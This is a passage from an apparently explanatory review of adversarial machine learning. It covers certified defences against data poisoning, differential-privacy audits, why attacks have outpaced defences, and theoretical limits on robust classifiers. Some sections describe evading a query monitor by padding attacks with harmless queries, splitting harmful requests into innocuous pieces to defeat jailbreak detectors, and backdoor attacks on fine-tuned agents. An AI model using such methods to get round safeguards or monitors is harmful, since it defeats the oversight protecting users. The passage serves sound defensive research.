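| 50,000 colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| 50,000 colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

More parts allow a larger gap but leave each classifier with less training data. A few dozen examples are enough for learning to classify digits, but not photographs. If the attacker can change only labels, every classifier can safely learn from all the images without their labels. Using this approach with 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi reached 89.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the predictions for at least half the test images withstood 392 altered labels.

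Certifying a large language model this way would be difficult. A certificate against the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used would need a gap of at least 500 votes, and so at least 500 models, each trained on about 0.2% of the data.

Developers can apply the method to fine-tuning more easily, because they start from a model that already works. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) has the fine-tuned models vote on each token and certifies two properties. Stability means that the poison cannot change the output at all, and validity means that it cannot produce a particular harmful output. Validity is easier to guarantee. If 60 of 100 models vote for one token, 30 for a second and 10 for a harmful third, an attacker might change the winner with 15 changes to the data, but needs at least 25 to make the harmful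 token win.

Ghitu and Wicker certified that an agent's tool calls would stay valid if as much as 0.5% of the fine-tuning data were changed. In separate tests with real backdoor attacks, voting cut the attack success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The main drawback is that many models have to run to produce each answer. The certificates also apply only to data that the developer partitions, so they don't cover poison in the original model's pretraining data.

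### Membership inference and differential privacy

Privacy attacks use a finished model to learn about its training data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker has a model and a particular record, such as one patient's file, and tries to tell whether the record was in the training set. A common method is to measure the model's loss, or error, on the record and infer that the record was in the set if the loss is unusually low. This is a demanding test of privacy because the attacker has to learn so little. If nobody can tell whether a record was used, nobody can extract its contents from the model either.

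Differential privacy limits this kind of attack by design. It is a property of the training algorithm, which must include some randomness. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one person's record, and let S be any set of models that the algorithm A might produce. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means one record hardly affects the result. With an ε of 0.1, one person's data can make an outcome at most about 10.5% more likely, apart from the small allowance δ. With an ε of 8, it can make an outcome almost 3,000 times as likely.

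DP-SGD is the usual algorithm for training neural networks with differential privacy. At each training step it calculates a separate gradient for each example, shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit, sums the gradients and adds random noise. The limit caps how much one example can affect the step, and the noise hides an effect of that size. A proof then bounds the total leakage over all the steps, which gives a value of ε.

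An attack can test that value. Let S be the set of models for which the attacker answers "yes". If the record was in the training data, the probability of a "yes" is the attack's true positive rate (TPR). If it was not, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR). The definition then becomes

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

and, ignoring δ, ε ≥ ln(TPR / FPR).

An attack that identifies 50% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members shows that ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9. An attack that identifies only 5% of members but wrongly flags just 0.1% of non-members gives the same bound. Either attack would refute a developer's claim that ε is 1. If the lower bound from an attack exceeds the upper bound from the proof, there is a mistake in the proof, the code or the audit.

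### Attacks that exposed false privacy claims

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) reports such a case. A new training method called Backpropagation Clipping had reached 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with a claimed ε of 0.21, about 30 times better than earlier methods.

The auditors took one test image, gave it a wrong label and a small checkerboard pattern to make it stand out, and added it to the 60,000 training images. They trained 100,000 models with the extra image and 100,000 without it. The attack classified a model as trained with the image if the model's loss on it was below a threshold. It did so for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and for 174 of the others. That is a ratio of about 28, while an ε of 0.21 permits a ratio of only about 1.23.

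Both rates are estimates, so the auditors calculated how far off they could be by chance. Even with a true positive rate as low as 4.491% and a false positive rate as high as 0.274%, ε had to be above 2.79. The auditors chose the image and the threshold using separate models, then discarded those models because reusing them would have biased the result. They estimated that only 1,000 models would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence, in about eight hours on one processor.

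The error was in the code. The amount of noise depends on how much one example can affect a training step, and the program had wrongly divided that effect by the batch size, 4,096, which made the noise too small by the same factor. Correcting the error made the model much less accurate.

Such bugs are common. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. Their tool runs a program on two datasets that differ by one record, and forces the random steps to give the same results both times. Any part of the program that is supposed to ignore private data should then behave identically. The tool also checks whether the inputs to each noise step differ by more than the program assumed. One library cleaned the data but then calculated a statistic from the uncleaned version. In another, certain settings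 reduced the noise to zero.

This method shows where the mistake is, unlike an attack on the finished output. The audit stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so there may be others. It found no violations in several libraries, including Google's and OpenDP.

### Auditing a model in one training run

Training thousands of copies of a large model for an audit is impractical, so newer methods use a single training run and many artificial records, called canaries. The auditor includes some canaries at random, leaves out the others, and then tries to tell from the training run which ones went in. Each canary acts as a separate trial. But *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that for some algorithms the resulting bound seems to stay below the true ε no matter how many canaries the auditor uses.

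*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the gap for DP-SGD. Earlier one-run audits gave each canary a score and reduced it to "in" or "out", which discards information. The new audit keeps the scores, measuring at every training step how far the noisy gradient points in the canary's direction and adding up the measurements. The totals for included and excluded canaries form two bell curves, and their overlap gives a bound on ε. For a model trained on CIFAR-10 with a proved ε of 8, the audit found a lower bound of about 6.7, compared with 4.7 and 3.3 from two earlier methods.

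The true value for that algorithm is therefore between about 6.7 and 8 if the scores follow bell curves, an assumption that Agrawal and colleagues support with a mathematical argument and experiments. The auditor also has to see the gradient at every step, which someone who only queries the finished model cannot do.

Auditors also use canaries on language models that have no privacy proof. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, had a language model write unusual but readable emails, planted 3,000 of them as canaries in fine-tuning data and kept another 3,000 as a control group. Each email's membership score is how much fine-tuning raised the probability of its text. The control group shows how high scores can be for text the model never saw. They also audited synthetic data, which developers sometimes release in place of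 a model, by training a second model on it and looking for traces of the canaries.

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) shows how much privacy training can weaken such attacks. When a Gemma model with a billion parameters was fine-tuned without privacy training, a membership attack ranked a random member above a random non-member 96.5% of the time, and an extraction attack recovered 94% of the canaries planted ten times. When the model was trained with a proved ε of 3, 5 or 8, the membership attack did no better than chance and the extraction attack recovered nothing.

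A proved ε of 8 permits far more leakage than the attacks found, so either the proved bound is loose for this model or the attacks are too weak. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) calls a similar guarantee, with an ε of 10, "formally almost vacuous", although it may still give useful protection in practice. It also notes that two training runs with the same proved ε can leak different amounts, so both are worth attacking.

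Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, show that a low audit result can leave an algorithm's actual privacy uncertain. They added a filter to DP-SGD that removes unusual examples during training, and canaries are unusual by design. Across a wide range of audits, the lower bound on ε fell, often to about zero, while the proved upper bound stayed the same. They acknowledge that either the filtered algorithm is more private than the proof shows or existing audits miss some privacy leakage.

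### Why attacks and proofs work well together here

Differential privacy is a precisely defined guarantee. An auditor knows which records were in the training data and so can check whether an attack succeeded without needing a judge to decide, as a jailbreak does. The guarantee is also what people want, or close to it, which is less true of the small limits on pixel changes used for image classifiers.

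The proof also covers every attacker, whatever their method or computing power. The standard proof for DP-SGD holds even if the attacker sees the model after every training step and knows all the other records. Later computation on the model cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. A new membership attack therefore cannot break a correct proof the way new attacks broke image defences. It can only raise the lower bound towards the proved value or, if the bound exceeds that value, expose an error.

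This protection reduces accuracy. Modi and colleagues cite a best accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 60% with an ε of about 1 and just over 80% with an ε of about 8, compared with over 99% without the protection. The guarantee also covers only one record at a time. If δ is zero and the same secret appears in ten records, the limit for the secret rises from ε to 10ε. Auditors can check this weaker protection by planting the same canary several times.

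## Why attacks have come before defences

Going by the dates, working attacks on machine learning have usually come before defences that last. Researchers often make the broader claim that attacks come before defences, but someone has often proposed a defence soon after a new attack, sometimes in the same paper.

The table gives approximate dates from published research. Evasion means making a trained model err, usually with an adversarial example. A defence counts as having held if its designers' claim is still roughly correct after others have attacked the defence, or if a proof supports the claim.

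| Attack | First published attack | First proposed defence | First defence that has held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 2004 on spam filters, 2013 on neural networks | 2004 for spam filters, 2013 for neural networks | 2017, for small changes to images |
| Data poisoning | 2006 | By 2008 | 2020, up to a proved number of changes |
| Membership inference | 2008 on published statistics, 2017 on learned models | 2006 | 2006, differential privacy |
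| Jailbreaks | 2022 | 2022 | None for unrestricted prompts |
| Prompt injection | 2022 | 2022 | None inside the model |

Adversarial training teaches a model with examples generated by an attack, so this defence could not have come before a good attack. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues also introduced adversarial training, but generating the examples took too much computation. The fast gradient sign method made the training practical a year later, though slower attacks still fooled the resulting models. In 2017, Madry and colleagues trained against a strong multi-step attack and produced a version that held up.

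Proven defences against data poisoning took longer to develop. In 2006 researchers corrupted the training data of programs that learned to recognise computer worms, and by 2008 others had proposed discarding training examples that made a filter less accurate. The partitioned training that Levine and Feizi described in 2020 was among the first methods with a proved limit on how much poisoned data can affect a modern classifier. In the 1980s, though, theorists were already working out how much malicious error in its training data a learning algorithm can tolerate.

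Differential privacy is the hardest case for the claim that attacks have come before defences. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined it in 2006. Two years later, geneticists showed that averages published from a DNA study can reveal whether a given person took part. By the time Reza Shokri and colleagues published their membership inference attack on machine learning models in 2017, others had already trained neural networks with differential privacy. If only attacks on machine learning count, the defence came about a decade earlier.

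But differential privacy was itself a response to attacks on databases. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that if a database answers enough questions about groups of people, and adds too little noise to its answers, an attacker can combine the answers to reconstruct nearly every record. Their result showed roughly how much noise a defence would need, and Nissim later helped define differential privacy. The definition covers any calculation on personal data, including training a model, so a defence against attacks on trained models was available before anyone had tried them.

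Jailbreaks don't fit the pattern neatly either, because a model has to be trained to refuse before anyone can get past the refusal. People got round the refusals of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, within days of its release in November 2022. Prompt injection got its name the same year, and people soon tried to stop it by putting quotation marks around untrusted text. Neither problem has a lasting defence inside the model, but both are only about four years old, which is how long it took to find a partial defence for image classifiers.

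### The argument that attackers have a built-in advantage

In February 2017 Goodfellow and Papernot asked why attacking machine learning seemed easier than defending it. Their answer, together with points that security engineers had made earlier, gives an argument with four premises:

1. An attacker needs only one failure, while a defender has to prevent all of them.
2. The defender has to commit to a defence before the attacker chooses an attack.
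3. No theory describes what the attacker's search will find, so the defender cannot prove that it will find nothing.
4. Searching costs the attacker little.

If all four are true and stay true, attackers should keep winning. Each of them is open to an objection.

### Paddy and Brian

The point about single failures applies to ordinary software too. Ross Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, imagines a large program with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to appear, on average. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and can spend 1,000 hours a year looking for bugs. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the benefit of 10 million hours of testing a year. The expected number of bugs that either man finds in a year is

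hours of testing × number of bugs / 1,000,000,000

Paddy finds one bug and Brian finds about 10,000. That is only 1% of the total, so the chance that Brian has already found Paddy's bug is about 1%. Anderson's paper gives the figures as 100,000 bugs and 10%, but finding that many would take 100 million hours of testing. The correction strengthens his point. Brian does 10,000 times as much testing as Paddy and will probably still miss the bug Paddy finds. He would need nearly 70 years to have an even chance of finding it first.

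Anderson considered three ways out. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security, in which case Paddy needs 100 volunteers to find one in a year. Perhaps one fix removes a whole class of bugs, as a new compiler (the program that translates source code into machine code) might do for one common memory error. Or perhaps engineers can make the part of the system that matters for security very small. The same formula shows why the number of bugs matters so much:

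| Bugs that affect security | Paddy's expected finds in a year | Brian's expected finds in a year | Chance that Brian has found a given bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 1% |

Brian is safer in the last row than in the first because Paddy has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding any bug, not because Brian is better at finding a given one.

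The example assumes that every bug is equally rare and that the two men search independently. Suppose instead that the program has 1,000 bugs, each taking a million hours to appear. Paddy still finds about one a year. But Brian, with his 10 million hours, now has a better than 99.99% chance of having found the same bug. The attacker's advantage therefore comes from failures that are very numerous and individually very rare.

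Researchers have studied whether real software runs out of vulnerabilities as people find and fix them. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2004), Eric Rescorla found little sign that this was happening in four operating systems, and argued that a well-intentioned researcher was unlikely to find the same vulnerability as an attacker. Ozment questioned both conclusions in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005). He used security announcements for Microsoft products to show that people often found the same flaw independently within a fairly short time. He also used better data on OpenBSD, another operating system, and found signs that its vulnerabilities were running out, though he did not consider the result conclusive. In his textbook *Security Engineering*, Anderson later cited a follow-up study in which the rate of newly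 disclosed OpenBSD flaws fell over six years, and concluded that software can improve with age in the right circumstances.

Neural networks seem closer to Anderson's original example. Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example near every image they tried, although random noise almost never produced one. Training on known failures can leave others in place, as it did for one of the simulated humanoids that Uesato and colleagues tested. But adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, so a defender and an attacker who use similar methods will find some of the same failures. Adversarial training tries Anderson's second way out, which is to remove a whole class of errors at once, and it has partly worked.

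### Seeing the defence first

An attacker who can study a finished defence can look for the vulnerabilities it leaves open. Goodfellow and Papernot compared the defences of 2017 to a game of whack-a-mole, because those defences closed some vulnerabilities and left others.

Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) gives a reason to doubt that openness favours attackers in general. In his model, engineers test a large system for t hours and fix every bug they find. The chance of a security failure on the next test is then about K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. If hiding the design makes every bug λ times harder to find, an hour of attack is only 1/λ as effective, but so was each hour of testing, so more bugs remain. The two effects cancel, and the chance of failure is still about K/t.

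The result depends on both sides facing the same difficulty. They did not in academic work on image classifiers, where designers usually tested their defences with weaker attacks than outsiders used later. Designers could remedy this by attacking their own defences as hard as an outsider would before publishing them. By 2020 nearly all of them were trying adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they chose. Better testing by designers has therefore removed only part of the advantage of going second.

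A company that runs its own model can also respond after an attack by blocking an account or changing the model, whereas researchers who publish a defence usually can't revise it after someone attacks it.

### Proving that the search will fail

Adversarial examples are solutions to an optimisation problem. For neural networks this problem is non-convex, so a search can stop at the best solution nearby when a better one exists elsewhere. Goodfellow and Papernot argued that without good theoretical tools for describing these solutions, it is very hard to show that a defence rules them out. An attacker doesn't need such tools, because anyone can check an adversarial example by running the model on it.

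This premise is weaker than it was in 2017. A defender can prove that no solution exists without describing what one would look like, by calculating an upper limit on how far any allowed change could move the model's scores. Levine and Feizi's certificate for poisoned data requires only counting votes. Differential privacy requires no assumption about the attacker's method, and Goodfellow and Papernot themselves suggested that defenders might take inspiration from it.

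A proof that a defence works must state which inputs or changes it covers. For images, researchers agreed on small pixel changes, although these are a poor match for most real attacks. Nobody has found an equivalent for jailbreaks and prompt injection, so attacks on those problems are still largely ahead of defences. Whether some systems are impossible to defend is a separate mathematical question.

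### The cost of searching

Attacking an image classifier can take very little effort when the attacker has the model, since a processor can test thousands of candidates without anyone noticing. A deployed system may be harder to attack. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on machine learning systems with millions of users and reports that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew all the software and the model's parameters. The paper therefore recommends that a system stop responding after several suspicious inputs.

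Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues tested that idea in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) by attacking classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and counting the queries. A white-box attack needed about 7 queries on average to fool an ordinary classifier and about 21 to fool one with adversarial training. A black-box attack needed about 63 for the ordinary classifier and about 72 for the one with adversarial training.

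Successive queries in such attacks are nearly identical, because each one adjusts the last. Eykholt and colleagues added a monitor called Blacklight, which stored the last 50 queries and flagged any new query too similar to one of them. With the monitor in place, the white-box attack on the adversarially trained classifier succeeded before detection in 7 of 100 trials, and the black-box attack in 13. The monitor raised no false alarms on about 132,000 ordinary images and voice commands.

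The attackers could adapt by sending enough harmless images between attack queries to push the earlier queries out of the monitor's memory. They then succeeded almost every time. Eykholt and colleagues reply that this still slows the attacker down. The attacker has to guess the size of the memory, and will get caught if the guess is too low or waste time or money on extra queries if it is too high.

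Their result applies only to attackers who have to search by querying the monitored system. Someone who has the model's parameters can search on a private copy. Someone without them can send varied, harmless queries, train a substitute model on the answers and attack that instead, a possibility Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge. The false alarm test also used collections of separate images and recordings, so it did not cover ordinary users who send consecutive frames of a video, which would produce many near-identical queries.

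### The comparison with cryptography

Attackers need only one failure and can see the defence first, but these conditions alone cannot explain why they do so well against machine learning. Cryptographers accept most of the conditions that are supposed to favour attackers. One way of reading secret messages is enough to defeat a cipher, and since the nineteenth century designers have assumed that the opponent knows how the system works and lacks only the key. Yet defenders have usually had the advantage in modern cryptography.

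One difference from cryptography is how much searching an attacker must do. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker must try, while the user's work hardly changes. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to go through every 128-bit key. No known setting makes a neural network exponentially harder to attack with so little effect on its users. In the experiment by Eykholt and colleagues, adversarial training roughly tripled the number of queries in the white-box attack and lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 93% to 83%.

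Cryptographers can also say exactly what they want to prevent. They might require that an attacker who sees an encrypted message can do almost no better than chance at telling which of two texts it contains. The designer of an image classifier wants it to agree with people about every picture, but nobody can write that as a formula. A cipher is also a small program, which is Anderson's third way out, while a neural network's errors may lie anywhere in its millions or billions of parameters.

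Goodfellow and Papernot say that defenders' advantage in cryptography depends on reasonable assumptions, including that engineers have implemented the algorithm correctly. Most ciphers also rely on the belief that certain mathematical problems are hard, and a better algorithm can prove such a belief wrong. Defenders did not always have this advantage, since codebreakers broke many of the ciphers used before computers. The balance between attack and defence in a field can therefore change, and precise definitions helped to change it in cryptography.

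### How research produces more attacks than defences

A rival explanation is that attacks have come before defences because of how researchers work. Designers who test a defence against a weak attack publish it too early, and an outsider then breaks it. Each time this happens, the record gains a failed defence and a successful attack, even if nothing about machine learning made the failure inevitable.

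Attack papers are also easier to get accepted, according to Eykholt and colleagues. They counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and 4 on defences against them at two large security conferences in 2023. An attack paper needs a working example, while a defence paper has to persuade reviewers that no future attack will succeed, and reviewers are suspicious after so many failures. In 2020, a reviewer rejected one defence as a clever form of gradient masking without describing an attack that would break it. Eykholt and colleagues take no position on whether that defence worked.

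The count of 21 to 4 is hard to interpret without knowing how many papers of each kind researchers submitted. It could reflect unfair reviewing or a shortage of defences worth submitting. The reviewers also had some reason to be suspicious, because new attacks had broken or weakened seven of the nine ICLR 2018 defences that Athalye and colleagues retested.

Eykholt and colleagues also complain that reviewers let attack papers assume too much. Their main example is an attack on a model meant to detect hospital staff opening patient records without good reason. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, makes extra requests to disguise the one that matters. The attack assumes white-box access to the monitoring model, which hospital staff would be unlikely to have, and it also needs the access log. A week's log held about 82,000 requests. The weaker version of the attack assumed accurate knowledge of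 30% of them, or nearly 25,000, while a doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of 140.

Real attackers often use simpler methods. Eykholt and colleagues cite a study of a deployed phishing-page detector. The study found a few inputs that someone had blurred, cropped or misspelled to avoid detection, and none of these changes came from a published attack algorithm. In another case, two fraudsters got past a Chinese facial recognition system with photographs, a face-swapping app and a modified phone that fed the images directly to the software. The app apparently let them try as often as they liked.

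These cases show that many published attacks are unrealistic, but they don't show that defenders would do well against realistic ones. Evtimov and colleagues agree that most real adversaries can't make tiny pixel changes and have no reason to limit themselves to such changes. But they conclude that no defence known in 2020, broken or not, offered a guarantee against the attacks most likely to occur, and that the cruder attacks were just as hard to stop. On this view, researchers' choice of threat model did hold defences back, because it led designers to work on the wrong problem.

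Incentives outside research matter too. Anderson compared countries' rules for disputed withdrawals from cash machines. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and banks there became careless. American banks spent less on security and suffered much less fraud. Anderson concluded that protection suffers when those who could provide it don't bear the losses when it fails. He also thought it rational for software companies to release a product early and fix its security later, because the first to win a large market often keeps it. These incentives could delay the use of a working defence, but they cannot explain why researchers lack one.

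### Whether language models have made the problem worse

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that adversarial machine learning for language models is making no progress. They say the field had not solved even the simplified problem of small pixel changes before it moved on to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Two of the four researchers, Carlini and Tramèr, had helped to break many of the earlier image defences.

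Membership inference and machine unlearning also raise problems of definition, as harmful answers do. In membership inference, an auditor has to know what counts as a member of the training data, but a language model may be able to recount the plot of a Harry Potter book from reviews and encyclopedia articles without having been trained on the book. Machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, originally aimed to produce a model indistinguishable from one that had never been trained on a given record. That goal was exact, but developers now want to remove whole subjects, such as how to make biological weapons, while keeping the biology that overlaps with them.

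Attackers can now also retrain some models, and some developers want to publish models that stay safe even after such retraining. Nobody studied this threat for image classifiers, because an attacker who could retrain one could trivially ruin its accuracy. The threat is serious for a language model, because the attacker wants harmful information from it and may not care if retraining damages its other abilities. A tester then has to search over changes to the model's parameters, and there are often a thousand times as many parameters as numbers in the input.

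A defence is harder to evaluate when it resembles the test. Suppose a defence filters a model's answers with a classifier much like the automated judge that scores them. The defence will score almost perfectly because the filter blocks nearly everything the judge would flag as harmful, but the filter and the judge will miss the same harmful answers. Companies also make evaluation harder by changing their models without announcing it, since two researchers who test the same product a month apart may be testing different systems.

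Some of these obstacles have shrunk, though the problem of defining harm has not changed. Rando and colleagues stress that people found stronger attacks than automated methods did, which left defenders without a good automated attack to test or train against. OpenAI's GPT‑Red has since outperformed human red teamers. Rando and colleagues also call rigorous poisoning experiments on language models infeasible because of the cost of training. This is still true of the largest models, but Souly and colleagues trained 72 models of up to 13 billion parameters for such experiments. Auditors who plant their own canaries at random know exactly which of these records were in the training data.

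Rando and colleagues answer four objections. The first is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy versions to real security. They accept that this may be true and value demonstrations of real vulnerabilities, but they think scientific understanding needs problems defined precisely enough that researchers can measure progress.

Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images. An image classifier must still output "cat" when shown a cat, whereas a language model should never explain how to build a bomb. A defender might therefore find the internal signal that precedes such an explanation and block the answer whenever that signal appears. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They add that researchers once hoped to detect adversarial images from similar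 internal signals, but attackers defeated those detectors.

Some companies try to make failures rarer by surrounding the model with layers of filters and monitoring and keeping the details secret. Rando and colleagues agree that this has protected users, but they worry that outsiders can't test such systems properly, so a serious weakness may stay hidden until someone exploits it. However, a company could use several layers and still let independent testers examine them with full knowledge of how they work.

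### Average-case and worst-case progress

Rando and colleagues say that the worst case has barely improved, although newer models may be harder than older ones to break with typical attacks. Average-case progress means that the attacks a system usually meets succeed less often, while worst-case progress means that the best attack the threat model allows does less damage, or that no allowed attack works.

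A system can improve a lot on average but very little in the worst case. Suppose a new version of a chatbot cuts the chance that an attempted jailbreak works from 5% to 0.05%, and that attempts succeed or fail independently.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, old version | Chance of at least one success, new version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 64% | 1% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.3% |

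Someone who gives up after 20 attempts will probably fail against the new version, but the change will barely affect an automated attacker that can make 10,000 attempts.

Results from 2026 fit this pattern. Several recent models resisted nearly all the attacks transferred from a public contest, yet Kurakin and colleagues' teams of AI agents still found attacks that worked. SecOPD is more encouraging because it held up far better than the earlier defence, even against a strong adaptive attack.

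The kind of progress that matters depends on the harm. If a spam filter misses one message in a thousand instead of one in ten, its users are much better off, even though a determined spammer can still reach them. A low average failure rate is much less reassuring when a single answer could help someone build a weapon.

Rando and colleagues want researchers to work on narrower, formally defined problems, as they once did with small pixel changes to images, so that they can measure progress against worst-case attacks. Eykholt and colleagues want threat models that describe real attackers and whole systems. These proposals tend to conflict because the problems that are easiest to define precisely have often been unrealistic. Differential privacy largely satisfied both demands, but nobody has yet written a comparable definition for a harmful answer.

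## Mathematical limits on robust learning

Attackers would keep their lead permanently if robust models were mathematically impossible, or possible but impractical to build. Since 2018, theorists have proved results of both kinds. Each result holds under stated conditions, so its importance depends on whether real problems meet them.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable:

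- No robust classifier exists.
- One exists, but finding it takes too much training data.
- One exists and the data would be enough, but finding it takes too much computation.
- Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

### The "no free lunch" theorem

Under the no free lunch theorem, every classification algorithm has the same accuracy on unseen examples when averaged over all possible datasets, which can seem to mean that attackers must win. Suppose an algorithm must label a new image "cat" or "dog". Half of all possible labellings make the image a cat and half make it a dog, so any guess is right half the time.

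That average includes datasets in which changing one pixel turns a cat into a dog. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that attacks with small perturbations rely on the opposite assumption, that a slightly altered cat is still a cat. This assumption rules out many of the datasets in the average, so the theorem no longer applies. In 2017 they left open whether a similar theorem holds for the remaining datasets. Later results start from narrower assumptions about the data.

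### Accuracy against robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η for class +1 and −η for class −1.

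Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. One weak feature is almost useless for predicting the class, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01. The average has the correct sign unless chance moves it three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so a classifier that uses it is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can shift the average from 0.03 to −0.03, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to 0.13%. The same attacker cannot turn a strong feature of +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without this attack.

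No cleverer combination of features avoids the choice. If the strong feature is right with probability p and a classifier has an error rate of δ on ordinary examples, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

With p at 0.95, the multiplier is 19.

| Accuracy on ordinary examples | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The proof considers conflicts, where the strong feature points to one class and the weak features match the other. In ordinary data, conflicts occur 5% of the time, and the weak features are then right. To be 99% accurate overall, a classifier must follow the weak features in at least 80% of conflicts. The attack reverses the weak features, so conflicts now occur 95% of the time and the weak features are wrong. The classifier cannot distinguish these conflicts from the ordinary ones because the inputs look exactly alike.

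The result requires an imperfect strong feature and an attacker who can shift each weak feature by at least 2η. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether standard image datasets have the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They measured the distance between training images of different classes as the largest difference in any pixel value.

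| Images | Usual perturbation limit | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two rows leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images. If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that labels each image with the nearest class stays correct under any change smaller than r. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on the size of a change. The data in these collections therefore do not force a choice between accuracy and robustness.

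This proof constructs a classifier using the location of every possible image of each class, so it does not show how to learn one. Images of different classes may also lie closer together outside the collections studied. But Yang and colleagues found that better training can improve accuracy both on clean images and under attack. On images of house numbers, they added dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, to one robust training method. Clean accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10%, and accuracy under a ten-step attack rose from 54.37% to 62.41%. A stronger attack might lower both accuracies under attack. An ordinary classifier was still more accurate on clean images, at 96.66%.

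### Errors close to almost every input

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) made a separate, geometric argument in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. They trained networks to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but an attack that moved points along the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

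They proved that this closeness follows from the error rate, whatever the model. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a bell-curve variable exceeds with probability μ. In 500 dimensions this gives:

| Share of the sphere misclassified | Greatest possible average distance to an error |
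|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.27 |

If errors become 10 million times rarer, the typical distance from a point to the nearest error less than triples. The proof uses the fact that almost all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. Gathering the errors in a cap around one pole keeps them as far as possible from other points, but a cap that covers even 1% of the surface reaches nearly to the equator, so most points are still close to an error.

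The bound does not apply to a model with no errors. Gilmer and colleagues obtained such a model by training a simpler network, better suited to spheres, on 50 million points. When trained on only a million points, the same kind of network had adversarial examples. Bubeck and colleagues note that a program could classify points by measuring their distance from the centre. With a cut-off at 1.15, it would be right on every point and withstand any move shorter than 0.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) derives another robust classifier for these spheres from the distances between data points.

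Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the geometric argument to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Take any class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of all possible images. If ε limits the overall length of the perturbation, the share of the class that is either misclassified or open to attack is at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

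U measures how concentrated the class is, and equals 1 if the images are spread evenly over all possible pixel values. When U and ε are both 1, at least 99.97% of the class is vulnerable, even though two CIFAR-10-sized images can be up to 55 apart.

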